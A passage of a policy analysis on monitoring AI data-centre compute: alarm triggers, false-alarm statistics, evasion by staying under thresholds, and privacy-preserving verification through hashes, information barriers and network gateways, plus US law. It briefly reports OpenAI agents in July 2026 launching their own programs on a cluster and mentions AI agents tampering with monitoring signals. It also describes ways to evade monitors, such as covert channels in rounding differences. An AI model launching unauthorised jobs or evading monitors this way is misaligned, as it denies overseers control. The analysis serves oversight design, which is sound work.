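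Some alarms need a faster response than others. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers banks and other financial firms, grades computer failures by numerical thresholds. Gomez and colleagues list these thresholds, which include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, two or more member states affected, and a financial impact above €100,000. Firms do their own counting, but numbers leave them less room to argue than a word like "serious" would. A compute rule could use the share of a site's chips involved, the number of hours the departure lasted, and the number of sites affected.

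### Five candidate triggers

| Trigger | Measurement | Innocent explanation | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training at a site that declared only inference | Site power meter or current probes | A long batch of test questions | Secret training, or an intruder using the chips |
| Chip-hours that don't match the job register | Busy time on the chips, compared with registered jobs | Jobs that ran slower than planned | Diverted chips, or a model running itself |
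| Undeclared growth of a cluster | Deliveries, serial numbers, satellite images | Spare parts or late paperwork | Preparation for an undeclared run |
| Emergency shutdown of a large job | Job register, with power draw as a check | A hardware fault or power cut | Loss of control of a model |
| Loss of the monitoring signal | Missing data from chips, probes or meters | A failed chip or network cable | Tampering by the operator, an intruder or an AI agent |

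**Undeclared training** is the trigger with the best evidence behind it, because researchers have detected training with current probes on real chips and with site meters in simulation. It would also cause some false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues point out that servers that only read users' prompts may, under steady heavy demand, have a power cycle like that of training. A large AI company could well have such servers, so it would have to declare them in advance.

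**Mismatched chip-hours** are better for finding other kinds of work, such as cryptocurrency mining. How well a job register like Scher and Thiergart's works depends on the margin the rule allows for honest errors. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the rule ignored mismatches of up to 1%, an operator could use 100 chips for something else all month. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that comes to about 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold for a model. Eight chips mining cryptocurrency would use 0.08% of the site's chip-hours, well within the margin.

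The register also has to record who approved each job, not just that it ran. When OpenAI's agents started their own programs on one of the company's clusters in July 2026, the cluster's software may well have listed those programs as ordinary jobs. A register copied from that list would have matched the chips' activity exactly.

**Undeclared growth** is slow to detect but fairly easy to check, since an inspector can count chips. The IAEA treats unreported changes to a plant's design or operating conditions as a possible anomaly when they are significant for its inspections. Reports of routine changes in stocks of nuclear material are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the changes occur. The same deadline would suit ordinary chip purchases, but the operator of an unexplained cluster should probably have to account for it within days.

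**An emergency shutdown** is the closest match to the nuclear rule, but the comparison is imperfect. A nuclear plant has a dedicated system for stopping the reactor, while a training job can stop because one chip fails. A rule that covered every early stop would mostly collect reports of hardware faults. A better rule would cover only stops that safety or security staff order, or that an automatic safety monitor carries out. The power meter could then confirm when the chips went idle.

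That narrower rule would not have covered the outage at OpenAI on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, because a crash caused the outage and nobody had ordered a stop. To cover it, the rule would also have to include events that should have led to a stop, as the nuclear rule for emergency cooling does. Deciding which events those are would require some of the judgement that a measured trigger is meant to remove.

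A shutdown rule could also discourage staff from stopping a job when they should. A short report with no penalty would reduce that problem, as would automatic stops.

**A lost signal** has to count as a trigger, because otherwise an operator could avoid every other trigger by unplugging the sensors. Ordinary breakdowns would set off this trigger more often than any other.

### How many false alarms would there be?

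A detector that works well on one chip can raise too many false alarms to be useful on 100,000. The monitor that Kimpson tested raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour, or three every second.

That rate is very uncertain, because it comes from a single alarm. If every chip were generating answers, Kimpson's upper limit of 6.3 false alarms per chip per hour would give the site 630,000 an hour. The true figure could also be far below 11,000. No regulator should set a rule for a whole fleet of chips until somebody has measured the rate for longer.

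A regulator could start by putting probes on only 100 of the chips, which would cut the false alarms to about 11 an hour. That is still about 270 a day from one site. But a large training run would affect many probes at once, so the verifier could ignore alarms unless several probes raised them at the same time.

Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds, so that a given probe is in false alarm for about one second in 3,200. If false alarms on different probes are independent, then when one probe goes off, the chance that at least three of the other 99 are also in alarm is about five in a million. With 11 false alarms an hour across all 100 probes, at least four would be in alarm at once by chance about once every two years.

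| Rule at a site with 100,000 chips | False alarms, if chips err independently | Chance of detecting training on a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any chip in alarm, with probes on all | 11,000 an hour | Almost 100% |
| Any of 100 probed chips | 11 an hour | Almost 100% |
| Three of 100 at the same time | One every eight days | 99.8% |
| Four of 100 at the same time | One every two years | 99.2% |

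The last column assumes that a probe always recognises training on its chip. Waiting for agreement does very little harm here, but it would make a small diversion almost impossible to find.

False alarms on different chips aren't independent, though, because the chips share software, cooling and power supplies, and often run the same model. An update that changes how chips idle could set off all 100 probes in the same minute. In Kimpson's data, the monitor with its final threshold flagged 0.1% of five-second windows on a single idle chip one day and 9% the next. If the cause of such a shift affected the whole building, requiring four probes to agree would make no difference.

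Gomez and colleagues note that DORA requires firms to combine related incidents that have the same root cause. Similarly, if a software update set off 100 alarms, an operator could cover them all with one explanation. The verifier would still have to check some of the chips involved, since the operator could use the update to hide the start of secret training.

Repeating a test helps only if each repeat adds new evidence. Kimpson's windows overlap, so neighbouring ones contain mostly the same data. Kimpson tried alarm rules ranging from two flagged windows out of three to five out of five, and the worst of them raised four false alarms while the chip was idle. A second check an hour later would be much more independent. It would miss short bursts of training, but a large training run lasts for weeks.

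### Counting sites instead of chips

A site meter produces far fewer alarms. Kimpson and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day, which would mean about one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites. Their simulation is consistent with a true rate from 0.05% to 0.44%, or between one false alarm every two days and about four a day.

An inspectorate could handle this many alarms. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, or about eight a day, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most compute alarms would need only a phone call and a look at some records.

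The daily figure assumes that the verifier restarts its running score each morning. If it never restarted, the chance of a false alarm at an honest site would stay below 0.1% however long it watched, but it would detect training more slowly because ordinary readings push the score down. After one honest day the score would typically be near 10^-24, and even obvious training would need about an hour and a half to raise it to the alarm level of 1,000. After an honest month it would need about 39 hours. Disguised training would take much longer, so restarting daily seems worth one false alarm a day across 1,000 sites.

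The five-minute windows within a day aren't independent either. In the simulations, a site's small background jobs keep the same rhythm all day, so a site that looks a little like training in the morning will probably still look like it in the afternoon. The 0.1% rate allows for this because Kimpson and colleagues measured it on whole days. But they didn't include the innocent jobs that imitate training. If one site in 200 ran such a job on a given day without declaring it, 1,000 sites would produce five more alarms a day.

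### How often would an alarm be real?

Even a trigger with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if the events it is meant to detect are rare. At a rate of 0.1% per site per day, a thousand sites operating year-round would produce 365 false alarms a year.

Assume that operators start ten secret training runs a year at these sites. Nobody knows the real number, which might be zero. If all of them used the strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested, the meters would catch 87% within a day, or 8.7 of the ten. The chance that a given alarm is real is then

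8.7 / (8.7 + 365) = 2.3%

| Assumed secret runs per year at 1,000 sites | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 365 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 365 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 87 | 365 | 19% |

If there were ten secret runs a year, about 42 of every 43 alarms would come from honest operators. An alarm alone is therefore too weak to justify fining a company or even publishing its name, but it is a reasonable basis for asking the company for an explanation.

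The later steps can then improve the odds. Suppose job records clear 95% of the honest operators and wrongly clear 10% of the guilty ones. The regulator would be left with about 18 honest sites and 8 guilty ones a year. It could inspect all 26, and nearly a third of the visits would find secret training. Those two percentages are guesses, and a guilty operator would have prepared its records carefully. But the alarm and the inspection should be separate steps, because the meter then only has to reduce 365,000 days of readings to a few hundred cases that people can look at.

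### Would the regulator drown in reports?

A simple numerical trigger can work badly, as cash reporting by American banks shows. Banks must report every customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, whether or not anything looks wrong. According to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, financial institutions filed about 167 million of these reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in the main government database over the same period.

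The US threshold for reporting cash transactions has stayed at $10,000 since 1972. Adjusting it for inflation would have raised it to about $72,880 in 2023 and eliminated at least 90% of the reports each year since 2014. As chips improve, cluster thresholds become outdated in much the same way.

Banks also have to report suspicious transactions, generally those of $5,000 or more. An employee or a computer program has to find a reason for suspicion, so fewer of these reports depend on the amount alone. GAO reported in 2020 that if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports but only 21% fewer reports of suspicious transactions.

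A compute trigger shares features with both. Software applies it, as with a cash report, but it detects a departure from what the operator declared, which is already a reason to ask questions. I therefore expect its reports would be more useful than cash reports, provided that operators keep their declarations up to date.

A regulator can also narrow a trigger later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) changed the nuclear rules to cut reports on events of little or no safety significance. Cutting reports that seem useless can be hard, because someone may be using them. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that higher thresholds would give them less information for their investigations.

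Too many alarms could do harm even if the regulator had enough staff to read them. People who have explained away 40 false alarms will probably explain away the next alarm too. OpenAI's staff explained away an alarm before the attack on Hugging Face, and a regulator that heard similar explanations every week might have accepted their explanation.

### Staying under the line

When a rule has a threshold, some people will deliberately stay just below it. Bank customers do this by splitting a large sum of cash into several deposits. In 1987 the US Treasury required banks to add up a customer's cash transactions in a day. Banks must also report transactions that someone appears to have split to avoid a report.

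An AI operator could split its work in the same way. Suppose the rule for a site with 10,000 chips exempts a mismatch of up to 2,400 chip-hours a day, and the operator hides 2,300 every day. A second limit on the monthly total would catch this. If that limit were 0.3% of the site's chip-hours for the month, or 21,600, the operator would cross it on the tenth day.

The monthly limit can be tighter than the daily one because honest errors partly cancel out over a month. If daily errors are independent, the 30-day average varies about 5.5 times less than a single day's figure. Errors that recur every day, such as those from a job that always runs slower than estimated, don't cancel out. The operator would have to correct its estimates or explain the difference once.

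Adding up also has to cover different sites, which is harder for a verifier than for a bank. A bank knows whose account the money enters, but a verifier with meters at two data centres can't easily tell whether two small unexplained jobs trained the same model. Even banks find adding up difficult. Some told GAO that the rules were unclear, and some law enforcement agencies said that large combined reports on unrelated people were no use to them.

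The regulator could also require an explanation when a site's mismatch repeatedly stays just under the limit. A site at 96% of the permitted amount for nine days in a row is unlikely to be making random mistakes. The regulator could also keep the exact threshold secret or change it at random, although operators would reasonably object to a legal duty with an unknown limit. A compromise would be to publish the threshold that triggers the duty to explain but keep the rules for choosing inspections secret.

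### When the readings stop

Chips sometimes vanish from the monitoring system for ordinary reasons. In *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026) studied failures at a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, between January 2025 and February 2026. In seven of the 69 recorded GPU incidents, a chip had "fallen off the bus", meaning that its host computer could no longer communicate with it.

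Five of the seven cases had complete records. In those five, temperature, power and activity gave little or no warning before some or all of the chip's readings disappeared. Five cases on two machines is a small sample. Bidollahkhani and colleagues also used the drop in data to determine when each failure occurred, so it isn't surprising that the readings vanished then. The lack of warning is more informative, because it means an honest operator often couldn't have predicted the gap.

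In a large cluster these faults would happen often. If each chip dropped out once in ten years (an assumption, since the study gives no rate per chip), a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 27 a day. Filing a separate notice for each would waste the time of both the sender and the recipient.

Gomez and colleagues suggest a better trigger for problems that never fully stop. Banks compare fraud losses with a normal level and escalate when the losses exceed it. A verifier could do the same with missing chips. If faults were independent, a site that normally lost 27 chips a day would very rarely lose more than 50, so a loss of 51 or more in a day could trigger a prompt explanation. The operator could report smaller losses in a weekly list. But Bidollahkhani and colleagues found that failures may recur on the same machine, so the verifier would have to allow for a few computers that fail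 repeatedly.

An operator could still hide eight chips among the day's ordinary faults. The verifier can make this harder by checking probes on the chips' power cables. A chip that has lost contact with its computer can't accept new jobs, so its probe should soon show little activity. If the probe shows hours of heavy work while the telemetry is missing, the chip isn't dead. An inspector can also ask to see the failed chips on the weekly list. Repair records and the cluster's own fault logs help too, but the operator controls those.

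The verifier should also add up short gaps in the readings over a week or a month, as it would small mismatches in chip-hours. The Göttingen system collected readings every ten minutes and counted a gap as a dropout only after 50 minutes. On 10,000 chips, a gap of just under 50 minutes would leave more than 8,000 chip-hours unobserved.

The rule should be stricter when the verifier's own meter or probe stops sending data. Governments must send the IAEA a special report if the agency's seals or surveillance arrangements change unexpectedly, and operators could similarly be required to report the loss of a meter within eight hours. The cause may be an accident, such as a cut cable, but a site has few enough meters that someone can check each one in person.

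## Can readings be checked without exposing secrets?

A regulator could learn that a site isn't operating as it declared without seeing the operator's code, models or customers' text. But both sides would have to trust whatever turns the readings into an alarm, and the methods that need the least trust are still designs or small experiments.

A model's parameters are probably the operator's most valuable secret, because anyone who copies them has the finished model. The model's design and training data would help a competitor build its own model. Customers' text may include medical records or unpublished software. An operator may also want to hide how many chips it has and when it trains models, since a rival could use this to guess when the next model is coming. A government that runs military AI might want to hide all of these.

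### What leaks out of a chip

Researchers have already extracted some of these secrets from physical signals. Maia (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, used a $3 sensor to measure the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable and worked out the model's detailed structure from the signal of a single query. Kimpson's current probe sits in the same place, so a regulator's probe could in principle reveal the same secrets. Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered a model's complete structure from several metres away, and *Kraken* (2026) describes attacks that recover parameters too.

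Customers' text can also leak. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many parts, called experts. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) reconstructed 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from records of which experts had handled each token. Adding noise to the records reduced the leak but did not stop it. Their reconstruction started from exact records, which a power meter doesn't supply, so the result is more worrying for devices that tap the network between chips.

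None of these attacks used a building's power meter. A meter that measures the combined power draw of thousands of chips a few times a second presumably reveals very little about any one model. It does reveal the site's total consumption and roughly when training starts and stops.

### Recording less

The simplest protection is to avoid collecting the sensitive signal. Gargiulo and Kulp found that most of the useful signal from an AI job lies below about 20,000 cycles per second, which is why their detector still worked well with far fewer readings. An electrical filter in front of the recorder could remove everything above that frequency, and the operator could inspect the filter. But nobody seems to have tested how much the remaining signal would reveal about a model's design.

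The verifier can also keep a summary and delete the readings. Kimpson summarizes about a million readings from each five-second window in 25 figures. These figures don't depend on the signal's overall strength, and the probe doesn't respond to steady current, so the verifier can check what kind of work a chip is doing without learning how much power it uses.

A site meter with a similar filter could probably track the rhythm of training without revealing the site's total energy use. Without that total, however, the verifier couldn't put an upper bound on the amount of hidden work. It would have to choose between the two kinds of check or accept that using both would reveal the operator's capacity.

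The operator also has to trust that the sensor does no more than agreed. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple, open design and that the operator oversee manufacture, scan every device and take apart a random sample. The operator could also physically limit how much data each device sends out.

### Warheads and information barriers

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a very similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the country that owns it doesn't want to reveal its design. One solution is an "information barrier". *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) describes this as a layer of electronics or software that hides the raw measurements and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. At a data centre, a sealed box could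 run the detector on a probe's readings, delete the readings and show only "alarm" or "no alarm".

Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe two ways such a device can test whether an object is a warhead. An attribute system checks for agreed properties. AVNG, a Russian system demonstrated in 2009, checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its isotope mix was right for a weapon. A template system compares the object with a recording of another object that both sides believe is a real warhead.

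AI detectors divide in much the same way. A classifier that looks for training is like an attribute system, while Kimpson's check against recordings of the declared work is like a template system. A template need not be very detailed. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best-known American system uses only 16 numbers, fewer than Kimpson's 25.

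The operator then has to be sure that the barrier isn't secretly storing the readings, and the verifier has to be sure that it would show an alarm when it should. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a digital device may contain millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to show.

Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no digital processor, from about 500 ordinary parts such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to test separately. It counts the neutrons that pass through an object during agreed time windows and displays the total on a row of lights. The raw signal passes through only 15 parts. In tests, the device distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium plates that stood in for a fake warhead. The researchers acknowledge that someone could still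 swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they have no certification procedure yet.

Kimpson's detector would be hard to build this way because it processes about 200,000 readings a second and uses 500 decision trees. The power draw of a whole building has a much slower rhythm, and the method that Kimpson, Baker and Graham used to track it requires only 20 readings a second. Kowitt and colleagues mention a proposal to use 1980s computers as information barriers, since their parts are easier to inspect. Such a computer could probably handle the slower method.

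### Is the template real?

Yan and Glaser call the authenticity of the template the most fundamental challenge for template systems. If a country supplies a fake warhead as the template, every matching fake will pass. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests that inspectors make a surprise visit and take a warhead at random from a deployed missile. That warhead is probably real, because the country's defence depends on it.

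The AI equivalent might be for a verifier to arrive unannounced and record chips while they serve paying customers. This is weaker evidence because a chip can serve customers and train a model within the same minute, and even a little hidden training in the reference recordings can cause the monitor to miss later training. The verifier would therefore have to control what runs on the chips during the recording, which requires more access than the later monitoring.

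Even good equipment may not persuade the parties. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) notes that fear of leaks has prevented the practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. A national regulator is in a better position than rival governments, because it can order a company to accept a meter and trade secret law gives the company some protection.

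### Committing now and opening later

An operator can commit to a record without showing it by sending the verifier a hash, a short code calculated from the record. Nobody can feasibly work out the record from the hash. If the operator later changes even one character of the record, its hash will no longer match the one the verifier holds.

Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a system like this for North Korea in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. North Korea might refuse to hand over a full list of its nuclear sites because an enemy could use the list to choose bombing targets. Instead, it would hash the details of each site, hash the results together in pairs, and repeat until a single "top hash" remained. It would hand over only the top hash. To reveal one site later, it would supply that site's details and one neighbouring hash from each level,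 and inspectors could recalculate the top hash without learning about any other site.

The design has an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map, including the empty ones, so its structure doesn't reveal the number of sites. If the United States suspected a particular place, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the original declaration included a site there.

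An alarm could work like those coordinates. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers:

1. Every hour, the operator writes an entry for each server, including idle ones, that states which job it ran. It adds a random number to each entry, because otherwise the verifier could hash the word "idle" and look for a match.
2. The operator combines the 1,250 entries and sends the verifier only the top hash, along with a signature and the hash of the previous hour's commitment. This ties it to its whole history of entries.
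3. A probe on one server raises an alarm at nine in the evening. The verifier waits for that hour's commitment before telling the operator, so that the operator can't rewrite the entry.
4. The operator opens that server's entry and supplies 11 neighbouring hashes. The verifier recalculates the top hash and compares the entry with the reading.

The verifier learns what one server was supposedly doing for one hour. Neither side has to trust the other's equipment, because both can calculate the hashes. But a matching hash shows only that the operator hasn't changed its record, which may have been false from the start.

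### How many entries need checking?

The site in this example produces 30,000 entries a day. Suppose the operator falsifies 1% of them, or 300, to hide work equal to 100 chips running all day. After the operator submits the commitments, the verifier picks 300 entries at random and checks whether each is true.

The operator must not be able to predict which entries it will have to open. Each side could choose a secret number and commit to it by sharing its hash. Both would then reveal their numbers and combine them to select the entries. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, suggests using public random number generators to choose which missile silos a country shows to be empty.

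Each chosen entry has a 99% chance of being honest, so the chance that all 300 are honest is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The verifier therefore has a 95% chance of catching at least one false entry:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give a similar example with 3,200 checks.

| Share of entries falsified | Chance of catching one with 300 checks | With 3,200 checks |
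|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 27% |

The number of checks needed barely depends on the size of the site. Three hundred would work about as well for 30 million entries as for 30,000. The verifier could also check ten entries a day for a month and have the same 95% chance overall of finding at least one false entry, provided the operator kept falsifying 1% of entries.

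Small diversions are harder to catch. If the operator hides one day's use of an eight-chip server, only 24 of the 30,000 entries are false, and 300 checks have about a 21% chance of finding at least one of them.

The calculation also assumes that the verifier recognises every false entry it opens. If it recognises only half of them, the chance of catching 1% falsification falls from 95% to 78%. An entry that the operator says it has lost should count as false, because otherwise the operator could hide false entries by claiming to have lost them.

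### Re-running the work

The verifier can test an opened entry by rerunning the job, but it needs the model, code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest a jointly trusted cluster, in which the verifier supplies and operates the chips inside a secure room, so that it doesn't have to trust the operator's hardware. To prevent leaks, the operator controls the area around the room, blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave, and lets out only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail". Rerunning jobs also reduces the amount of work that a power meter could miss.

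The checks could require little computing. Re-running 300 server-hours takes 2,400 chip-hours, so one such check a month would keep fewer than four chips busy on average. Large training jobs would be harder to check, because each server depends on data from thousands of others, and the operator would have to save that data or re-run a larger part of the job.

A bigger difficulty is that the same job doesn't always give exactly the same output. Chips round numbers as they calculate, so a change in the order of the calculations can change the result slightly. If the verifier tolerates these differences, the operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 200,000-chip cluster could smuggle out 40 million bits a second this way, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. They point to software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released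 in April 2026, which makes a large model's results repeatable, supposedly with little loss of speed.

The verifier's chips could also contain a hidden flaw if they come from the same manufacturer as the operator's. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the code to run on another kind of chip as a check. One expert they interviewed said an exact software imitation of the operator's chip might cost around 10,000 times as much to run.

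### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that records hashes of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It would work like this:

1. All the data passes through the gateway, which overwrites the technical fields where the operator could hide a message. It also releases the data on a fixed schedule, because the timing could carry a message too.
2. The gateway hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to the verifier. Passive splitters in the optical fibre give the operator its own copy of them, so it can confirm that nothing else is going out.
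3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The operator sends the original data to a trusted cluster, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same traffic.

No processor in the gateway needs the trust of both sides, because each can watch what the other's equipment sends.

Very short texts are easy to guess from their hashes. If the gateway hashed every token separately, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens that a model uses and match the results to the gateway's hashes. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single specialised chip could work out any plausible passage shorter than seven tokens in a month. They recommend hashing at least ten tokens, or 100 network packets, at a time.

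The operator would have to keep the original data for as long as the verifier might ask for it. For a site with 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes a year, or around €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They consider this small, at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. But the operator would also be keeping everything the model wrote to its customers for a year, which might worry those customers more than power monitoring would.

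The gateway is meant to stop an operator from getting the results of secret work out of the site, but it would not directly detect the work. It also can't stop very small leaks. An operator could fake a hardware failure and encode information in the moment an answer breaks off. With a normal number of failures, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send about 1,000 bits a day this way, which is enough for a few sentences but far too little for a model.

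For incident reporting, the hashes might be most useful after the event. If OpenAI's chips had been behind such a gateway in July 2026, investigators could have checked whether the transcripts they received matched everything the models had sent out. They could detect a missing transcript more directly this way than with any other method here.

### Evidence from the chip itself

A chip could also report on its own work. In confidential computing, the parties encrypt their data so that only a program they have both approved can read it. The chip runs the program and signs the result. A verifier could then learn that a job used a certain model and passed a certain test without seeing the model.

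Companies already sell versions of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected part of a computer and publishes the approved versions of the model and its software. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software.

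The verifier then has to trust the chip and everyone who designed and made it. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that 55 vulnerabilities were found in 2024 in security features of this kind from Intel and AMD. Such flaws matter most when the operator is a government with its own laboratory and physical control of the chips.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the checks in a separate secure processor beside the AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they match. A protective case might destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. Both the verifier and the operator would have to trust this processor, but its designers could make it simpler than an AI chip and wouldn't have to sacrifice security for speed.

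Zero-knowledge proofs use mathematics in place of trusted hardware. The operator calculates a proof that a statement is true, and the verifier can check the proof without seeing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that a particular model produced a particular answer. However, calculating a proof is very slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues say in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that existing systems can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They propose checking samples of the model's calculation instead, which takes much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee.

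A more practical use might be proving simple facts about the job register, for example that the hidden entries add up to no more than the site's declared chip-hours. The proof would show that the numbers in the register were consistent, but inspectors would still have to find out whether they were true. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) develops a related system for warhead inventories, in which each side can challenge the other's past commitments and see only selected information.

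### What could a regulator install now?

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research. Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about any method that depends on chips or sensors. Work from 2026 has produced real measurements with current probes and a detailed gateway design, but not a complete system for a data centre.

| Method | What exists | What is missing |
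|---|---|---|
| Slow or filtered readings | Probes and meters on sale, tests on single chips | Tests of what the readings still reveal |
| Sealed alarm device | A prototype for warheads | A version for data centres |
| Hash commitments | Standard software | An agreed format for job records |
| Jointly trusted cluster | Chips and secure rooms | A working example that both sides accept |
| Network gateway | Most of the parts, a slow simulation | A complete device and attempts to break it |
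| FlexHEG | Designs | A tested device |
| Confidential computing | Commercial services | Chips that can resist a government |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Slow proofs for large models | Proofs fast enough for routine use |

Most of these methods could work with existing chips. Scher and Thiergart thought one version of FlexHEG could probably be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to chips already in use. Those two years have passed, and Cankaya and colleagues still list tamper-proof cases for AI chips among proposed solutions. The strongest network taps, which would record all traffic between individual chips, need redesigned hardware around each chip.

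Confidential computing is the main exception. Commercial versions run on today's chips, but a version that could resist a government would probably need new ones. Baker and colleagues put the cost of replacing 4 million H100 chips at $120 billion, or $30,000 each. O'Gara and colleagues list cost, the time needed for large-scale production, and protecting chip owners' privacy among the open problems.

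Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. Inspections are probably the best starting point for a national reporting law. A regulator could install slow site meters, collect hourly hashes of the job register, and send inspectors to look at the opened entries on the operator's premises. The inspectors would see some secrets, as tax inspectors and financial auditors do now. An agreement between rival governments would need the trusted clusters and sealed devices much sooner, because neither side would let the other's inspectors see those secrets.

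### Does an alarm give away too much?

An operator could object that even a count of alarms might show that a company had started a new project, if several came in one week. Anyone who broke into the regulator's database could see these counts for every company at once.

One way to judge the objection is to measure the information in bits, where one bit is what you learn from a fair coin toss. If an honest site has a 0.1% chance of an alarm each day, a daily "alarm" or "no alarm" signal carries only about 0.01 bits on average, or about four bits a year. But a tampered device that signals every second could send up to 86,400 bits a day, so the operator would want it to signal as rarely as possible. A daily signal would be frequent enough for a site meter meant to detect long training runs, but too slow for catching an intruder.

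Bits don't measure commercial value, though. Knowing about a single alarm just before a product launch might be worth a lot to an investor. The operator can avoid many of these alarms by declaring the new work in advance, with the details in a hashed entry to keep them secret. The regulator can also inspect some sites at random, as it would want to do anyway, so that a competitor who hears about a visit can't tell whether there was an alarm.

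An operator's explanation of an alarm usually reveals more than the alarm itself. To clear itself, the operator may have to tell an inspector which job was running, for whom and why. Opening a single entry limits the disclosure to one server and one hour, but the operator will have to open many more to prove it wasn't training across the whole site.

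## Could a law require such measurements?

Congress could probably require operators of large AI data centres to report hardware readings, if the law let operators contest inspections and protected their trade secrets. No US regulator has general power to demand such readings today. The European Commission can ask AI developers how much computing went into a model, but it would struggle to get live readings from a data centre.

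### What American law already allows

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries the country needs for its defence. This was quick because Congress didn't have to pass a new law, but it also meant that the next president could end the reports with another order. The Commerce Department's proposed rule requiring quarterly reports never took effect.

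A future president could use the act again. But a duty to explain odd power readings would be harder to justify as a survey of defence industries than a quarterly list of clusters, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The current administration seems unlikely to try. Its June 2026 order on frontier AI expressly declines to authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Because a duty to report is not a licence, the order doesn't rule it out, but it doesn't authorise it either.

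Chip location is the measurement Congress has come closest to requiring. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock of them. A House committee approved a version 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

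The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed several acceptable methods, including site audits, certificates from American companies, and a "ping" test, in which a trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. The test could reveal that registered chips had moved, but not whether they were training a model. The act also covers only exports, so it wouldn't apply to a cluster in Texas.

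Export rules already include a threshold for computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on renting out advanced chips in foreign data centres. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies based in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100 chips.

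The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a foreign data centre starts renting enough of them to a Chinese company, the change of use requires authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This may be the closest American law comes to a compute trigger, because a change in how someone uses the hardware creates a legal duty. But the evidence of that change comes from customer lists rather than metering. If a data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

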